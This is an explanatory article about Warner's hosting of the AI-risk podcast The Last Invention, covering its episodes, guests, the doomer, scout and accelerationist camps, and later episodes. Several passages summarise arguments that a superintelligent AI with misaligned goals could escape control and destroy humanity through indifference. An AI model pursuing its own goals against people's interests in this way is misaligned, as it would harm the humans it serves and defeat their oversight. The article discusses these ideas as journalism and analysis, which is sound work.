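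Other sources describe Warner's and Mills's roles less precisely. Harris's page calls the series an investigation by Warner and Mills, in that order, and describes both as its reporters without mentioning a host. EnterpriseAM's *Will AI be humanity's last invention?*, a short recommendation, describes Warner as hosting "alongside" Mills and then refers to "both hosts". It also calls Warner an NPR journalist two years after he left, so it is weak evidence about job titles.

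That mistake is easy to understand. In the eighth episode, Warner introduces the show and narrates the Geneva scenes. About ten minutes in, before the first break, he says Mills will explain who the accelerationists are, meaning the people who want AI built faster. After the break, Mills narrates, sorting them into investors, heads of AI companies and socialists who want machines to take over miserable jobs. He then interviews two of them: Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, and Guillaume Verdon, who is better known online as Beff Jezos. A listener who joined at that point would take Mills for the host. He speaks enough to be called a co-host, but the credits did not list him as one.

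After the eight episodes ended, Longview kept adding to the feed, beginning with an interview with the columnist Ezra Klein on 19 December 2025. In January 2026 Mills interviewed Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and in February the show featured people who think the industry is overselling AI. The feed's credits list no host for any of these episodes and don't include Warner. He returned in April as the reporter of "Wetwear", which Longview had first made for Reflector, and discussed it with Mills on air. Two months later, his newsletter profile still described him as "Host of The Last Invention".

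## Hosting The Last Invention and writing about AI

Two terms recur in the original series. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means an AI that can do nearly any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence means an AI far more capable than people, and one guest defines it as exceeding all of humanity combined. Warner and Mills sort the people who take this prospect seriously into three camps: accelerationists, who want it sooner; scouts, who want the world to be ready; and doomers, who want governments to stop superintelligence before anyone builds it. All three camps believe such machines are possible, so they argue mainly about what to do.

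The eight episodes last about seven hours. Warner and Mills begin with the present dispute, then go back to Alan Turing, the British mathematician who predicted in 1951 that machines might take control. The third episode traces AI from programs that played checkers, chess and Jeopardy to the scientists who insisted that machines should learn for themselves. The fourth is about Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who warned of superintelligence and then raced to build it. The fifth covers the months after the release of ChatGPT, when a chatbot seemed to fall in love with a journalist and Altman asked the Senate to regulate his industry. The last three episodes cover the doomers, the scouts and the accelerationists in turn.

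The history prepares listeners for the argument at the end. People wrote the rules that early chess programs followed. In a neural network, the approach that Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio defended for decades, the program adjusts a vast set of internal numbers until its answers are right. The doomers' case starts from the fact that nobody can simply read the program's reasons off those numbers. The fourth episode explains why fear did not slow anyone down. A founder who expects AGI anyway and distrusts his rivals will think it safest to build it first. His rivals reason the same way, so they speed up when they see another competitor.

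Turing proposed his test in 1950 to replace the question of whether machines can think, which he considered too vague to answer. The episode summary describes it more loosely, as an alarm for when machines were getting close.

### How Warner hosts

In the first episode, "Ready or Not", Mills presents the claims, and Warner restates them in plain words and asks what follows from them. Warner plays an informed newcomer, although he also worked on the series as a reporter.

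One of these exchanges is about AI that builds better AI, the step that would lead from AGI to superintelligence. The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also outdo them at designing machines. It could build a better machine, which could build a better one still. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to control it.

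If machines did the research, people would no longer set its pace. But research would still need chips and time for experiments, and each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Robin Hanson, an economist and a guest in the second episode, has argued since 2008 that the gains would probably spread across many firms instead of being concentrated in one lab.

Warner also remarks that indifference from an AI might be worse than hatred. An enemy at least notices people and may want something from them. An AI that pursued its own goal without caring about people could destroy them as a side effect, much as builders destroy an ants' nest when they clear a field. Hinton hopes to avoid this with an AI that does care. In an interview for the series, he told Warner and Mills that people could realistically coexist with something much more intelligent only if it were the mother and they were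 the baby.

Warner's remark about indifference is good hosting because it replaces the angry robots of science fiction with the danger that researchers worry about. It is also a premise of the doomers' case, and Warner supplies it himself. Asking what follows from a claim clarifies it without testing whether it is true. Clarity was most of what Rough Translation needed, because Warner's task there was to explain what people meant, but a show about forecasts also needs someone to doubt them.

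### Doomers and accelerationists

Warner and Mills open the sixth episode with a guest who traces both doomers and accelerationists to the Extropians, a group of futurists from the 1980s who hoped that technology would overcome ageing and death. Warner then announces "the case for stopping the AI race before it's too late" and says that, surprisingly, it starts with extreme techno-optimism. Max More and Natasha Vita-More, two leading Extropians, are guests. Eliezer Yudkowsky, now the best-known advocate of a ban, wrote on the group's mailing list in the 1990s, when he still wanted superintelligence as soon as possible.

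This history makes the doomers harder to dismiss, since they once longed for the technology they now oppose. Two of them, Nate Soares and Connor Leahy, then make the case. Leahy founded the AI safety company Conjecture, and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Yudkowsky. The book argues that companies can neither choose exactly what goals an AI acquires in training nor check them reliably afterwards. It also argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would have no reason to leave people the resources they live on, and that people would get no second try. Critics mostly dispute that imperfect training would lead to goals so alien that nobody survives, because models trained on human writing also pick up a good deal of what people value.

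The accelerationists also get a friendly opening, at the Geneva conference where the insect-sized drone landed on Warner's palm. The charm of this scene has less to do with the argument, because a drone that inspects tomato plants is a narrow tool, and a person could welcome it and still want to ban superintelligence. The accelerationists have a stronger point. They argue that building quickly is a duty because delay harms people, such as those who die of a disease that a more advanced AI might have helped to cure. Warner leaves most of the argument to Mills, so his own part in the episode is lighter.

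The three camps get nearly equal time in their own episodes. Over the whole series they do not, as the credited guests show.

| Camp | Own episode | Main advocates | Their other episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doomers | Episode 6, 57 minutes | Nate Soares, Connor Leahy | Leahy: 1, 2 and 4 |
| Scouts | Episode 7, 55 minutes | Liv Boeree, William MacAskill | Boeree: 1 and 3; MacAskill: 1 |
| Accelerationists | Episode 8, 54 minutes | Reid Hoffman, Guillaume Verdon | None |

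By the time Hoffman and Verdon speak, listeners have heard Leahy in four episodes. Hinton and Bengio, who both fear what they helped to invent, appear in three and four episodes respectively. Both belong in any history of neural networks, so the subject partly explains the imbalance. Still, the optimists have one hour to answer six hours of worry.

The posts accompanying the episodes lean slightly the same way. Longview headed its post on the doomers with the question "Should Superintelligence Be Illegal?" and its post on the accelerationists with the slogan "Accelerate or Die", which it put in quotation marks. Warner did not write either post.

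### The essay on Musk and Page

Warner's essay "The 'Species-ist' Slur" came out on 27 October 2025, in the one week of the run without a new episode. Its subtitle is "Are we building our own replacement?", and its title refers to a quarrel between Musk and Google co-founder Larry Page. Reletter lists what is probably the same essay under the title it had in Warner's newsletter, "How AI Inherits The Earth". The newsletter version opens beside a swimming pool on a Napa estate, where Musk is celebrating his birthday. Warner writes that Musk was turning 44 according to The New York Times and 42 according to his biographer.

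Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes Business Insider's account of the quarrel, in which Page accused Musk of being a "specieist" who preferred humans to the digital life forms of the future, and Musk replied that he was pro-human. Philosophers already used "speciesism" to mean prejudice against animals, and Page applied the idea to machines. According to Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed people in intelligence or even consciousness, since that would simply be the next stage of evolution.

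Page's argument depends heavily on whether the machines are conscious. If the machines that replaced people felt nothing, nobody would be left to enjoy the future, however intelligent the machines were. Musk's answer is also incomplete, because loyalty to humanity is a good reason to protect living people but doesn't settle whether conscious machines could be worthy successors. The same issue underlies the eighth episode, because Verdon helped found effective accelerationism. Astral Codex Ten quotes another Business Insider headline, according to which the movement's followers "Don't Care If Humans Are Replaced By AI".

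These are Page's, Musk's and Verdon's positions, not Warner's. Calling Page's term a "slur" in his title leans towards Musk's side, since it presents the term as an insult more than an argument, but an editor may have chosen the word.

### Warner's own view of AI risk

Warner describes how he joined the project in a letter dated 16 October 2025, published as the post *How Fear Fueled the Race to Build Artificial Intelligence* (Warner, Mills and Boll, 2025). He calls Mills an old friend who pulled him in, so their friendship probably had a lot to do with Longview choosing him as host. At first he thought Mills had "gone off the deep end", because Mills was describing futures out of science fiction and asking serious people how likely AI was to cause human extinction. After doing his own reporting, Warner came to take the subject as seriously as Mills did, and the more he learned, the more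 he wondered why so few people were talking about it.

Warner admits that the reporting made him feel half-crazy at times. He wanted to treat the concerns as credible without seeming credulous. A post by Steve Inskeep, a host of Morning Edition who had often worked with him at NPR, encouraged him. Inskeep had interviewed the Democratic politician Pete Buttigieg, who said that the country was badly under-reacting to AI and that the changes might be bigger and faster than any since the 17th century. The press instead picked up Buttigieg's remarks on his own party and Jeffrey Epstein. Warner concludes that the race came from technologists' ambitions and "our own boundless capacity to ignore". Hinton suggested to Warner and Mills that the people building AI might ignore the danger too, because "your brain chooses thoughts that make you look good".

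So Warner has stated a view, though a limited one. He thinks the risk is serious enough that people should weigh it before the changes arrive, and that the public has paid too little attention. The letter contains no probability of extinction, date for AGI or policy proposal. He is closest to the scouts because he wants people to consider the risk in advance, but he doesn't call himself one.

The letter also shows how hard it is to avoid being credulous. Warner writes that nobody's answer to Mills's question about extinction was near zero, but that applies only to the people Mills asked. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio for work on neural networks, has put the risk below that of an asteroid strike.

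Warner makes a smaller mistake about Musk, who in 2017 asked a meeting of American governors to regulate AI. In the letter, Warner has Musk telling them that AI is far more dangerous than nuclear weapons, but Musk said that at the South by Southwest festival in March 2018. He told the governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilisation, so the error changes the wording more than the point. Warner's better evidence is an email that Musk received less than a week before he spoke to the governors. It came from Ilya Sutskever, a leader of OpenAI, which Musk was then funding. Sutskever warned that the world was unprepared for drastic changes in capability, and in the same email he set out a plan to win the race by locking down "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

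### Reception and the missing sceptics

Independent reviews of the series are scarce, and its most prominent supporters had a part in it. Sam Harris is a guest in the first two episodes. Tangle, which introduced the subject to its readers as "the debate of all debates", had worked on the story with Longview. EnterpriseAM had no such connection and recommended the series, but too briefly for a full review.

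The most serious objection to the series is that its three camps leave out people who doubt that AGI is near. The camps favor racing, stopping or preparing, and each position makes sense only if something enormous is coming. At least two of the 23 guests credited across the eight episodes are known for doubting the industry's story. Hanson has long expected human-level AI to take much longer than most of the other guests do, and the journalist Karen Hao, who wrote *Empire of AI*, regards AGI as a vague goal that helps companies justify their power. But Hanson appears only in the episode on Turing, and Hao only in three of the historical episodes. No episode presents the doubters' case in full, and LeCun, the obvious person to set against Hinton and Bengio, is not a guest.

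The likelihood of AGI is part of the story because the series was introduced in the first episode as an account, for the general public, of what was coming. The narrower focus is still partly reasonable, since the series was about a dispute among people who expect AGI and could not cover every dispute.

A better reply came on 20 February 2026 with "The AI Skeptics". At 76 minutes, it was the longest episode in the feed as of June 2026. Mills and his colleagues divide the sceptics into three groups. The writer Ed Zitron regards the AGI race as a con by the technology industry. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, thinks that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, cannot reach AGI without new ideas. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, accepts that AI is powerful but expects institutions to adopt it slowly, as they did earlier technologies. His objection is the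 hardest to reconcile with the original series, because better models would not refute it. Warner is not credited on the episode.

The first episode had described a race to build AGI within the next few years. On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its predicted dates earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

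### Work after the original series

In late 2025, Warner invited newsletter readers to his call-in show, offering them a look at how someone who runs a frontier AI lab thinks. His next substantial work on AI was "Wetwear", a 40-minute report from April 2026 on computers made with living brain cells.

In "Wetwear", Warner and Mills swap their roles from the first episode, so Warner brings the strange claims and Mills discusses them with him. Warner takes listeners into the lab of Hon Weng Chong, an Australian computer engineer who founded Cortical Labs. Chong's device keeps human neurons alive in a dish and connects them to a computer. The episode notes describe the cells as learning the video game Pong through reward and punishment, which makes the process sound more familiar than it is. In the original experiment, electrodes signalled the ball's position to the cells, and the cells' electrical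 activity moved the paddle. The cells received a regular signal when they hit the ball and random noise when they missed. Over time they kept the ball in play longer, apparently because activity that led to the regular signal became more common.

The title of the researchers' 2022 paper on that experiment attributes "sentience" to the cells. Other neuroscientists objected to the word because a system can adjust to signals without feeling anything. Warner and Mills also discuss what the cells might feel.

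Chong's customers include medical researchers, crypto gamers and roboticists. One of the roboticists, Minas Liarokapis, who runs the company Acumino, is the other guest. His conversation returns to AGI and the idea that it might be reached through a robot's skin instead of its brain. The most speculative part is about putting a chip of pre-programmed neurons back into a human head. The story suits Warner better than the debate over superintelligence did, because he has a place to visit, an object to look at and, according to the notes, a slight smell to describe.

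The other later episodes, made without Warner, are mostly interviews about politics. Ezra Klein discussed the role government should play. Steve Bannon and Joe Allen, the technology editor of Bannon's programme War Room, argued for breaking up the big technology companies and against federal efforts to override state oversight of AI. On 16 April 2026, Longview released a 20-minute interview with a man charged with attempting to kill Sam Altman. Its team had contacted him several months before the attack, after he posted on the chat platform Discord as "Butlerian Jihadist", a name taken from the war against thinking machines in the *Dune* novels. He explained how he came to believe that humanity would survive only if someone stopped AGI.

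Warner ends his newsletter version of "Wetwear" by asking readers to take a three-second poll to help him bring them more of the stories they want. It was still his latest issue in June 2026.
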